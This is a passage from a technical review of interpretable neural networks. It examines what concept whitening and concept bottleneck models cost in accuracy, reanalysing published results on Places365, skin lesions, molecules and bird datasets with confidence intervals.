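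Suppose there are n examples with d features each, and n is no larger than d. If we compute the whitening from the training and test data together, K becomes the identity matrix, so the dot product of any two different examples is zero. A test photograph of a dog is then no more similar to training photographs of dogs than to those of trucks, and the network's predictions are no better than chance. If we compute the whitening from the training data alone, the network can still interpolate between training examples, but it generalises less well. When n is larger than d, whitening removes only part of the information, and Wadia and colleagues expect little effect when n is much larger.

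Their experiments mostly agree, although whitening still did harm with more examples than that expectation might suggest. Dense networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, performed at chance after full whitening when there were fewer examples than features. Even with about ten times as many examples as features, a 20% gap remained between whitened and unwhitened training. A convolutional network also generalised worse after whitening, though the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

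A linear model shows how this can happen even though whitening is invertible. Gradient descent first learns the directions with the most variance. If these contain most of the signal and the others mostly contain noise, stopping training early leaves the noise unlearned. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so the model learns signal and noise at the same speed. If n is larger than d and training converges, the linear model makes the same predictions with or without whitening, as the absorption formula implies.

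The theorem doesn't cover whitening a hidden layer of a pretrained network, because the network still receives ordinary photographs, its first layer is convolutional, and its weights were already trained on unwhitened data. Even if we treat the layers after the module as a separate model that takes the hidden activations as inputs, those layers don't start from random weights. There is also far more data. With 7 × 7 feature maps, the 1.8 million training photographs in Places365 give about 88 million vectors of 512 numbers, although vectors from the same photograph are not independent.

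This doesn't prove that whitening a hidden layer is harmless. One epoch of fine-tuning is a form of early stopping, so the order in which the later layers relearn their directions could affect the result. Wadia and colleagues suggest that less complete whitening may largely remove the harm, and IterNorm has roughly that effect because it stops its iterations early.

### The ceiling on what concept scores can predict

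A concept bottleneck replaces the activations z with a set of scores c computed from them. Any classifier that uses c is also a way of classifying z, since it could compute c as its first step. The best possible accuracy from c therefore can't exceed the best possible accuracy from z. In information theory this follows from the data-processing inequality:

I(y; c) ≤ I(y; z),

where y is the label and I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The two sides are equal only if z adds nothing about the label once we know c. Otherwise, the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss rises by exactly the difference, I(y; z) − I(y; c).

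Suppose the label is the majority of three independent fair bits, and the activations contain all three, but a bottleneck passes only the first two to the classifier. Half the time these two bits agree, which determines the label. The other half, they differ, so the label depends on the third bit and the classifier can only guess. Its best accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. More data, a larger network or longer training can't improve on this.

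| Bits visible | Best accuracy | Lowest cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 |

The second bit does not raise the best possible accuracy, which is already three quarters with one bit. It does reduce the loss considerably, because the majority is certain when the two bits agree and is a guess only when they differ. If we measured only accuracy, a bottleneck that dropped the second of two visible bits would appear harmless.

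A missing concept lowers accuracy less when the visible ones help to predict it. If the third bit matched the first 90% of the time, the classifier could use the first bit to break ties, and its best accuracy would be ½ × 100% + ½ × 90% = 95%. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives an exact formula for the best accuracy in a model where the concepts follow normal distributions. There too, the loss comes from the part of the missing concepts that the visible ones can't predict.

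Some ceiling on accuracy is normal in practice. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) observes that in most real problems the chosen concepts don't fully determine the label. But a ceiling causes a loss only if it is below the original network's accuracy. If the original majority classifier was poorly trained and scored 70%, a two-bit bottleneck could match or beat it.

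The limit comes from what the scores mean, not how many there are. Nine binary scores have 512 possible combinations, enough to encode which of 365 scene categories a network has chosen. But if the scores have to represent "bed", "sky" and seven other named things, they cannot also serve as an arbitrary code for the category. Some bottlenecks predict better than their named concepts alone would allow, so their scores must also contain other information.

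### What a residual path gives up

A residual path removes the limit on accuracy by sending additional activations r to the classifier alongside the concept scores. In the three-bit example, adding the third bit brings the best possible accuracy back to 100%. If r contains everything in z, the model can use the original classifier unchanged, so it can always match the original network.

In exchange, the concept scores no longer account for the whole prediction. If r contains all three bits, the classifier can be perfectly accurate while ignoring the two named scores. Correcting a wrong concept score would then not change the answer. The 505 unnamed axes in concept whitening have the same role, which is one reason to expect it to lose less accuracy than a strict bottleneck.

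Designers can limit how much the residual path takes over. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add the contributions of known concepts and other information just before the output, so that the score for each possible next token splits exactly into parts. They also describe an earlier design with an "unknown" channel, in which a training penalty pushes that channel's directions towards right angles with those of the known concepts. But channels at right angles can still share information, as in the whitening example, where two such channels had a correlation of 0.8.

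### Does an accurate interpretable network exist, and would training find it?

Rudin argued on theoretical grounds that when many models are equally accurate, at least one is probably interpretable. Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given kind whose training loss is within a chosen amount θ of the lowest possible. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when this set contains no interpretable model.

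Semenova and colleagues prove that a large Rashomon set contains simple models if similar models have similar losses and every model in the set lies within some distance δ of a simpler one. Each non-overlapping ball of radius δ that fits inside the set contains a different simpler model, so the set has at least as many simple, accurate models as it has balls. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) illustrates the argument with four balls, which contain at least four simpler models.

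They also calculate how large the set must be in an artificial case where the simple models are a random sample of all models. If 1% of 100,000 models are nearly optimal, a sample of 526 is enough to give a 99% chance that their guarantee holds. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, the sample must contain 5,156 models. But interpretable networks aren't a random sample of networks, and nobody knows what percentage of the networks with a given architecture are nearly optimal for a dataset like Places365.

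Neural networks do seem to have many different solutions of similar quality. Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers from different random starting weights, and all of them reached about 91% accuracy. Connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a general linear map kept nearly all the accuracy. A map that could only reorder and rescale channels lost noticeably more, so the networks had not simply learned the same channels in a different order. The result does not show whether any of these solutions has channels that people can name.

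The theorem's second condition is the difficult one for interpretable layers, because it assumes that an interpretable model is always nearby. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They tested decision trees and polynomial regression on 52 datasets from a public repository, which is very different from converting an image network.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduces the first method for approximating a Rashomon set in computer vision, and *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) extends the search to concept bottlenecks. Both look for good models within one interpretable architecture. Finding many equally accurate concept bottlenecks doesn't show whether any of them is as accurate as an unrestricted network.

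*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on which models a learning algorithm may choose. It splits a model's error into the lowest error any permitted model could achieve and the extra error from limited data. A restriction can raise the first part but not lower it, and it can lower the second by leaving fewer ways to overfit. For instance, the best unrestricted model might have an error of 10% and the learned one 16%, while the best interpretable model has 12% and the learned one 14%. Accuracy can therefore fall, stay the same or improve. With enough data, the benefit of less overfitting disappears, but any increase in the lowest achievable error remains.

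Even if an accurate interpretable model exists, finding it may be too hard. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of an easy-to-read rule that answers yes if any of three lists of conditions is fully met. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can always learn an accurate rule in that form, even from data that such a rule generated. An efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent rule written as one long list of three-part conditions. But with 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are 8 million candidate conditions for that list, so the result may be accurate but almost unreadable.

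This result shows that training may not produce a good interpretable model even when one exists. It covers the worst case for logical rules, though, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning a network must fail. Semenova and colleagues note that a Rashomon set can also consist of several separate regions. A brief fine-tune starts from one trained network and usually stays near it, so it could miss an equally accurate interpretable network in another region.

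## What happens to accuracy when one normalisation layer is replaced by concept whitening?

When a linear layer follows the new module, a network can provably keep its accuracy. Most image networks have a ReLU there instead, so the loss has to be measured experimentally. In the largest experiment, Chen and colleagues converted four networks trained on Places365, and average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. However, ResNet18 lost a full point when concept whitening (CW) replaced a late layer, and on one set of medical images CW lowered AUC by three points. Later papers still treat preserved accuracy as a general property of the method. For example, *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes CW as making individual layers interpretable "without hurting performance".

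### Four networks on Places365

VGG16 is a plain chain of layers, ResNet18 and ResNet50 have skip connections, and DenseNet161 passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block. In each of five runs, Chen and colleagues drew three of the MS COCO concepts at random, converted one layer and measured accuracy on the validation photographs after the extra epoch. They repeated this at several depths and averaged the results.

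| Network | Original top-1 | With CW | Change | Rough 95% interval | Change in top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% | −0.3 | −0.6 to 0.0 | −0.4 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% | −0.6 | −0.9 to −0.3 | −0.4 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% | +0.2 | −0.1 to +0.5 | +0.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% | +0.2 | −0.1 to +0.5 | +0.4 |

The intervals are calculated from the averages of Chen and colleagues, who did not publish the intervals themselves. The calculation assumes that both versions of a network were tested on the same 36,500 photographs and that, for 10% of the photographs, only one version was right. If that share were 20%, each interval would extend about 0.14 percentage points further in both directions.

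Sources disagree on the number of validation photographs. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 36,500 but also gives a figure of 50 per category, which would total 18,250. The larger total matches the 100 per category given in *Scene Recognition with Prototype-agnostic Scene Layout*. Even with 18,250 photographs, the interval for ResNet18 would exclude zero.

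ResNet18 therefore probably lost accuracy, though less than a point on average. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point, but not half a point. For comparison, the original DenseNet161 beats the original ResNet18 by only 0.8 points, although it has about nine times as many layers.

### Accuracy and concept detection at different depths

The average for ResNet18 hides a larger loss near the end of the network:

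| Layer with CW | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy (%) | 53.9 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 53.9 | 53.7 | 53.5 |

Accuracy falls from the original 54.5% by 0.5 or 0.6 points when the replacement is at the 12th layer or earlier, and by 1.0 point when it is at the 16th. Under the same assumptions as before, the interval for the change at the 16th layer is −1.3 to −0.7 points, so that version would fail a non-inferiority test with a one-point margin.

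ResNet50 also did worse with CW in later layers than in earlier ones, but its accuracy dropped abruptly. With CW at each of five depths from the 2nd layer to the 14th, accuracy was 55.2% or 55.3%, about half a percentage point above the original model's 54.7%. At each of eleven depths from the 17th layer to the 47th, it was between 54.6% and 54.8%, close to the original. Depth alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy dropped suddenly but barely changed before or after, so an unreported difference between the training runs may have contributed.

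The other two networks showed no trend. VGG16 scored between 53.2% and 53.5% at all twelve depths, and DenseNet161 scored 55.5% or 55.6% at all four. Every VGG16 result is below the original 53.6%, but the twelve comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same original score and the same photographs.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well each axis detects its concept. They held back some of the cropped MS COCO objects, scored them on the axis, and calculated the AUC for separating the concept's own crops from crops of the other 79 kinds of object. For ResNet18, they give these figures:

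| Concept | AUC at layer 2 | AUC at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| Person | 0.757 | 0.966 |

At the 2nd layer, a random photograph of a bed scored higher on the "bed" axis than a random photograph of another object only 69% of the time. The highest-scoring photographs suggest that this was because the early axes responded to colour. The "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and the "bed" axis responded to warm colours. One photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but higher for "bed" in deeper ones.

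The AUC also depends on how we reduce a feature map to one score. The table uses the mean of block maxima, as Chen and colleagues did. Using the plain mean instead lowers the AUC for "bed" at layer 16 to 0.853, and using the single highest value lowers it at layer 2 to 0.589.

Chen and colleagues compared the concept whitening (CW) axes with concept directions fitted to the unmodified network and with that network's best single channel for each concept. Across 14 concepts and eight depths, the CW axes generally had higher AUCs than either alternative. A high AUC shows that an axis ranks examples of its concept above other examples, but the axis may still contain information about other concepts.

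Another measure is the ratio of the similarity between images of different concepts to the similarity between images of the same concept. At layer 16, this ratio averaged 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with CW. It fell less than the raw similarity between concepts did, because whitening also made images of the same concept less alike.

So ResNet18 loses the most accuracy where its axes detect their concepts best. A user who wants a "bed" axis that responds to beds, not just to warm colours, should expect a loss closer to 1.0 points than to the average of 0.6.

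The accuracy loss may have causes other than better alignment. When concept whitening is at layer 16, few layers remain to adapt to the altered activations. Layer 16 also has 512 channels, so its covariance matrix is harder to estimate than that of layer 2, which has 64. Whitening layer 16's activations without rotating them would help to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

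### What the missing controls could hide

Without a fine-tuned control, the ResNet50 results don't show how much of the change in accuracy came from CW and how much from the extra epoch of training. If the extra epoch alone would have raised the original model's accuracy from 54.7% to 55.3%, then CW lowered accuracy very little in the early layers and by 0.5 to 0.7 points in the later ones. But if whitening the early layers produced the gain, CW in the later layers may not have lowered accuracy at all.

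Comparing depths partly makes up for the missing control, because every converted network trained for the same extra epoch. That epoch therefore can't explain why ResNet18 scored 0.5 points lower with CW at layer 16 than at layers 4 to 10. But it could have caused the half point that ResNet18 lost at every depth, for instance if the learning rate was too high for a network that had already finished training.

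It is also unclear how using more than nine concepts would affect accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 with between three and nine concepts, averaging over three random sets of concepts and over depths. Going from three to nine lowered top-1 and top-5 accuracy by less than half a point, which they describe as no significant effect. But half a point is nearly as large as the average accuracy loss for ResNet18. If each extra concept lowered accuracy by as much as this limit allows, naming all 80 MS COCO objects would lower it by about six points more than naming three. The true loss could be far smaller, since the rotation is invertible however many axes have names.

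Dai and colleagues tested the hierarchical version of concept whitening (CW) on 9,173 agricultural images and concluded that it improves interpretability without hurting predictive performance. With ResNet50, plain CW averaged 69.25% accuracy over five runs, and the full hierarchical version averaged 69.49%. But they did not report results for an ordinary ResNet50 with batch normalisation, so the comparison doesn't show whether whitening itself lowered accuracy.

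Accuracy also varied widely between runs, with spreads of 3.93 points for plain CW and 3.20 for the hierarchical version. If these are standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference between the two averages extends about five points each way. The experiment therefore couldn't rule out a substantial loss of accuracy for the hierarchical version, even relative to plain CW.

### Skin lesions

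Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 to recognise malignant skin lesions, with and without concept whitening, and tested it on about 1,810 images. The standard network had a balanced accuracy of 71.65%, and the networks with concept whitening averaged 72.26% across the different depths at which a layer was replaced. Many channels in the standard network were almost perfectly correlated, so the researchers suggest that removing these correlations may have helped training and reduced overfitting.

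The test set is too small to confirm an improvement of 0.6 points. If the two classes were equally common, the unpaired 95% interval for the difference would be −2.3 to +3.5 points. Chen and colleagues describe the classes as imbalanced but don't give the proportions, and imbalance makes balanced accuracy less precise. If only 20% of the test lesions (about 360) were malignant, the interval would widen to −3.0 to +4.3.

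If the classes were equal in size and 10% of the images were classified correctly by only one of the two networks, a paired comparison would give an interval of −0.9 to +2.1 percentage points, which still includes a loss of almost a point.

In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) found that plain CW reduced performance on two other skin datasets. They took ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained them for 100 epochs to classify skin disease. For Derm7pt, they used 827 images to separate melanomas from moles and replaced the 8th normalisation layer of ResNet18. For SkinCon, they used 3,230 images in three classes (malignant, benign and non-neoplastic) and replaced the 16th normalisation layer of ResNet50.

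| Network | Derm7pt AUC | Derm7pt accuracy | SkinCon AUC | SkinCon accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet | 89.48% | 84.48% | 80.85% | 78.85% |
| Plain CW | 86.50% | 83.85% | 79.49% | 78.28% |
| Concept-attention whitening | 88.60% | 84.79% | 80.47% | 79.00% |

On Derm7pt, AUC fell by 3.0 points, much more than it varied between the three runs (the standard deviations were below half a point). On SkinCon it fell by 1.4 points, about 2.5 standard errors, which isn't quite significant with three runs for each network.

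Variation between runs doesn't include the uncertainty from a small test set. Hou and colleagues describe a split with 15% of images for testing. If they used it for both datasets, Derm7pt had only about 124 test images. Each image would then account for 0.8 points of accuracy, more than the 0.63-point gap between the standard network and CW. The result suggests that CW can reduce accuracy more than it did on Places365, but doesn't show precisely how much.

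Hou and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to differences between medical and everyday images. A skin image often shows several concepts and has no bounding boxes, like those in MS COCO, to mark where each one is. The average activations for one concept therefore include information from others.

Concept-attention whitening addresses this by training a separate classifier to locate each concept, then averaging activations only over the region it finds. This recovered 2.1 of the 3.0 AUC points lost on Derm7pt. The method was slightly more accurate than the standard ResNet on both datasets, but the differences were smaller than the sampling error.

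### Molecules and crystals

Graph neural networks represent a molecule as atoms connected by bonds. Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, adapted CW to these networks, using chemical properties such as molecular weight as the concepts. They reported that CW improved both classification and interpretability. La Rosa (2024), a co-author, describes the experiments further in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*.

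La Rosa replaced several normalisation layers in each network, rather than one, and fine-tuned for up to 50 epochs because graph networks needed longer than the single epoch that was enough for Places365. Four standard datasets record whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier (BBBP), blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease (BACE), is toxic in clinical trials (ClinTox) or inhibits HIV. The table gives the AUC before and after conversion for the best architecture on each dataset, with four kinds of original normalisation.

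| Original normalisation | BBBP | BACE | ClinTox | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.86 → 0.93 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Layer | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.71 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| Instance | 0.60 → 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.58 → 0.92 | 0.61 → 0.81 |
| Graph | 0.59 → 0.89 | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.56 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.80 |

Replacing batch normalisation with concept whitening raised the AUC on three datasets and left it unchanged on the fourth. On BACE, the average AUC over 15 runs rose by 0.07, with standard deviations of at most 0.02, so chance differences between runs don't explain the gain. La Rosa suggests that concept whitening encourages the network to represent information that distinguishes the classes.

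The comparison has no control network that was fine-tuned without concept whitening, so the extra training could also have helped accuracy. A large gain from ordinary fine-tuning is less likely, though still possible, because the original networks had already trained until 20 epochs passed without improvement.

An experiment on ClinTox suggests that the choice of concept had little effect on the gain. La Rosa tried eight concepts one at a time, and each raised the AUC from 0.86 to between 0.91 and 0.95. Concepts as different as molecular weight and the number of hydrogen-bond donors gave similar improvements, so whitening or further training probably produced most of the gain. La Rosa then used scores like these to choose the concepts for the main ClinTox experiment. If those scores were measured on the same test molecules, the final result is somewhat too high.

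The networks that gained most in the table were those that performed worst before CW was added. An AUC of 0.60 is not much better than guessing, and La Rosa suspects that instance and graph normalisation suited these architectures badly. A rise from 0.60 to 0.92 is therefore weak evidence of how CW affects a network that already works well.

The clearest loss came from replacing LayerNorm on ClinTox, where the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.71. LayerNorm rescales every input by a different amount, which a fixed whitening matrix can't reproduce. But on the HIV dataset, the same replacement raised the AUC by 0.10.

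Joseph and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training graph networks under identical conditions to recognise how layers of atoms are stacked in 33,520 simulated crystalline compounds. The network with batch normalisation reached 85.58% accuracy, and the one with concept whitening reached 84.94%. If a tenth of the compounds were in the validation set, the unpaired 95% interval for the 0.64-point difference would extend about 1.7 points each way. The result is therefore compatible with both no loss and a two-point loss.

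The training settings affected accuracy more than the choice of layer did. When Joseph and colleagues varied the weight of the concept loss, the concept whitening (CW) network scored between about 81% and 85%, while the batch-normalised network fell to about 68% at the smallest weight. With half the data, CW scored about 84% and batch normalisation 79%.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that CW makes performance more stable. However, a batch-normalised network with almost no concept loss is close to an ordinary classifier, so its score of 68% is surprising. The concept loss may have helped the network by teaching it about the angles between atoms, or that training run may have gone badly. Repeated runs would help distinguish these possibilities.

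They also predicted whether compounds were non-magnetic or had one of two kinds of magnetic order. The concept-whitening network was 82.6% accurate with nine concepts. Accuracy was slightly higher with the largest number of concepts than with fewer, which is mild evidence against accuracy falling as concepts are added. However, they did not report a batch-normalised network's accuracy on this task. At least 73% of compounds of each stacking type were non-magnetic, so always answering "non-magnetic" would score about 73% or more.

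### Does whitening or rotation affect accuracy more?

Some experiments vary only the whitening or only the rotation. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, tested whitening without concept alignment. They trained ResNet18 from scratch for 100 epochs on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 70.31% with ordinary batch normalisation and up to 70.63% when iterative whitening, the method that CW uses, replaced the first normalisation layer.

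Accuracy reached 71.62%, a gain of 1.31 points, when every second normalisation layer was also whitened and a whitening layer was added before the final classifier. On 50,000 validation photographs, the unpaired confidence interval for this gain is about ±0.6 points, so the gain exceeds the sampling error. ResNet50 improved by a similar amount, from 76.20% to 77.28%. *Stochastic Whitening Batch Normalization* (2021) also reports better accuracy on new images after replacing batch normalisation with whitening layers.

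Whitening more layers doesn't always improve accuracy. When Huang and colleagues replaced every batch normalisation layer of ResNet18 with whitening, accuracy was no higher than when they replaced only the first. Accuracy fell to 68.15% when they applied a different whitening algorithm, based on the Cholesky decomposition, to many layers. They attribute such losses to the noise that arises because each batch produces a different whitening matrix.

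These networks had 100 epochs to adapt and kept the learned scale and shift that concept whitening omits. The results show that whitening is compatible with high accuracy, but they don't show that one epoch is enough to convert a trained network.

The choice of rotation can considerably affect performance. La Rosa tried five ways of turning a concept's activations into a single score. The score affects only the rotation, yet the choice of method changed performance on the main task. On HIV, the best network had an AUC of 0.80 before conversion. Its AUC was still 0.80 with either the maximum or the mean of the positive values, but fell to between 0.74 and 0.76 with the other three methods. A non-linear step after the rotation could explain the difference.

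Hou and colleagues found a similar effect on Derm7pt. Their concept masks, which also influence only the rotation, raised the diagnostic AUC from 86.96% to 88.60% and the concept detection AUC from 74.79% to 77.40%. The two improved together, unlike in ResNet18 on Places365, where the layer with the best concept detection had the lowest accuracy. But random masks produced half of the diagnostic improvement, raising the AUC to 87.78%, so locating the concepts correctly explains only part of it.

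CW may lose some accuracy because of how it computes the whitening matrix used after training. Chen and colleagues average the whitening matrices from different batches. Huang and colleagues instead averaged the covariance matrices and calculated one whitening matrix from the result, which raised accuracy from 71.26% to 71.62% in a ResNet18 with many whitened layers. A gain of that size would offset about a third of the loss that Chen and colleagues measured at layer 16, but nobody has shown that it carries over to a converted network with only one whitened layer.

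## What does it cost to make the prediction depend only on named concepts?

Concept whitening at the 16th layer of ResNet18 left 505 of the 512 axes unnamed, and the later layers could use all of them. In a concept bottleneck, the classifier receives only the scores for named concepts. In published comparisons, this restriction lowered accuracy by 0 to 39 percentage points. Most of that range comes from how the researchers chose the concepts and how strictly they enforced the bottleneck.

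### Training a bottleneck from concept labels

Koh and colleagues resized a layer to one unit per concept and added a loss that penalises the difference between each unit's output and its concept's label. The feature extractor Φ then outputs concept scores, which the classifier g turns into a prediction. They compared three ways of training Φ and g.

In independent training, Φ learns to predict the concept labels, and g learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. In use, g receives Φ's predictions instead, including mistakes it never met in training. Sequential training fits Φ first and then fits g to Φ's predictions, so g can learn to discount a score that is often wrong. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

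task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses).

A small λ lets training adjust the concept scores to suit the task. At zero, the result is a standard network trained without the concept labels. As λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training.

Koh and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks for two tests. One used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The other used 36,369 knee X-rays, for which the network predicted a four-level arthritis grade from ten clinical features such as bone spurs. Lower is better in both columns of the table, and the X-ray errors are root mean square errors in grades.

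| Model | Bird error | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Concept labels but no bottleneck | 16.2% | 0.425 |

Koh and colleagues' description of the bottlenecks as comparable to standard networks is fair for the X-rays but less so for the birds, where the joint model lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy and the other two lost more than six. If half of the photographs were used for testing, as is usual with this dataset, the unpaired 95% confidence interval for the joint model's drop in accuracy is about 1.0 to 3.8 points.

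The last row of the table is a control, a network that also learned to predict the concepts but whose answer didn't have to pass through them. On birds it beat the standard network, so training on the concept labels helps even without a bottleneck. It also beat the joint bottleneck, which was trained on the same labels, by 3.7 points. On X-rays, the labels alone produced about 70% of the bottleneck's apparent gain.

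The loss on birds comes from errors in reading the attributes off the photographs, not from a shortage of concepts. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, by majority vote, to remove labelling noise. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, trained a simple classifier on these true attributes, and it identified the species every time. Koh and colleagues' sequential and independent models got 3.4% of attributes wrong, or about four of the 112 per bird. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since a photograph that hides a bird's belly can still have a label for the belly's colour.

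The X-ray task suits a bottleneck unusually well, because radiologists use these same clinical features to assign the grade. Its classifier was also less transparent than the one for birds, because Koh and colleagues predicted the grade from the features with a small three-layer network instead of the single linear layer they used to predict species from attributes.

Losch and colleagues faced the same choice in 2019, when they put a layer of concepts into a trained segmentation network, which assigns a category to every pixel. *Contextual Semantic Interpretability* (Marcos et al., 2020) reports that the loss of accuracy was negligible, but that the layers after the concepts were so non-linear that it was difficult to study how the concepts led to the output. A linear classifier solves that problem, but its limitation is that each concept adds the same amount to the score whatever other concepts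 are present.

### Keeping the trained network frozen

Koh and colleagues' method needs concept labels for the training images and retrains the whole network. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) replace the trained network's final classifier and leave the rest unchanged.

Let z be the activations that the frozen network outputs for one image. For each concept, the method fits a concept activation vector cᵢ to 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. These images can come from a different dataset. The score for the concept is

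sᵢ = (z · cᵢ)/‖cᵢ‖².

A linear classifier then predicts the answer from the scores alone:

output = Ws + b.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights W. Part of the penalty is proportional to the weights' absolute values, which pushes many of them to zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts.

Suppose that z has three numbers and that two concepts lie along the first two axes. Images with activations (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) both get the scores (2, 1), so the classifier must treat them alike. To recover such lost information, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual path:

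output = Ws + b + Rz + r.

They train W and b first, freeze them, and then train R and r to correct the remaining errors. The table gives their results in per cent. COCO-Stuff contains images of everyday scenes and is scored by mean average precision, which summarises how well the model ranks images that contain each object above those that don't. HAM10000 and ISIC contain images of skin lesions.

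| Dataset and measure | Concepts | Original | Concepts only | With residual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 170 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 170 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff, mean average precision | 170 | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| Birds, accuracy | 112 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000, AUC | 8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC, AUC | 8 | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

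Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the version without a residual path scored 11 points lower than the original model on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ISIC. These results don't support their claim that it is comparable to the original on every dataset except CIFAR-100. They also write that it matches the original on ISIC with only eight concepts.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method lost only 2.4 points of accuracy on birds, without retraining the network. That is not clearly better than Koh and colleagues' result, because the original network identified only 61% of birds, compared with 82.5% for Koh and colleagues' standard network, and so had less accuracy to lose. The method has a clearer advantage in labelling, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that an ordinary concept bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations to match it on birds.

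### Why a residual path can always restore the accuracy

The original classifiers in these experiments are linear in z, so we can write them as Vz + v. The concept scores are linear in z too. If S is the matrix whose rows are cᵢ/‖cᵢ‖², then s = Sz, and the model with the residual path computes

(WS + R)z + (b + r).

Setting R = V − WS and r = v − b recovers the original classifier exactly for any W and any set of concept directions, including meaningless ones. So when the hybrid matches the original, we learn that training found a good R, but not whether the concepts are good.

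Training doesn't always find a hybrid that matches the original model. The hybrid scored 1.7 points below the original on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points below on CIFAR-100. Each test set has 10,000 images, so both differences are larger than the sampling error. On ISIC, the hybrid's average over ten runs had a standard error of 5.6 points, so how much performance the hybrid recovered there is almost unknown.

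By the same algebra, the strict version can reproduce the original only if the directions that separate the classes in V are combinations of the concept directions. Separating two classes takes one direction, while separating 100 can take up to 99. This may be why eight concepts were nearly enough to classify lesions as benign or malignant in HAM10000, while 170 concepts fell 18 points short on CIFAR-100.

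*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original experiments. It generally reproduced the claim that the method preserves performance, but not the claim that people can improve a model by editing its concepts. In its user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% when people removed concepts they thought irrelevant, and to 74.1% when concepts were removed at random.

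They also tried the method on sound recordings, using concepts from labelled examples and concepts from text:

| Dataset and concepts | Original | Concepts only | With residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K, from text | 61.3% | 55.8% | 60.3% |
| UrbanSound8K, from examples | 61.3% | 41.1% | 46.2% |
| ESC-50, from text | 67.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| ESC-50, from examples | 67.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |

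Midavaine and colleagues take these results as support for the original claim. The ESC-50 results look more like counterevidence, because the bottleneck lost 27 to 39 points and the residual path recovered at most one point. If the original classifier was linear here as well, there is a residual path that restores all its accuracy, and the problem was in training it.

Opsahl and Antun also built bottlenecks with a residual path, which skips the concept layer. On small datasets, these were generally more accurate than both plain bottlenecks and standard networks. They designed the models for accuracy and did not claim they were interpretable. On birds, the models got 15 or more concepts wrong for about half of the images, which is roughly what guessing would give. That is far worse than in Koh and colleagues' experiment, possibly because Opsahl and Antun kept the image network frozen.

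### Concepts taken from language

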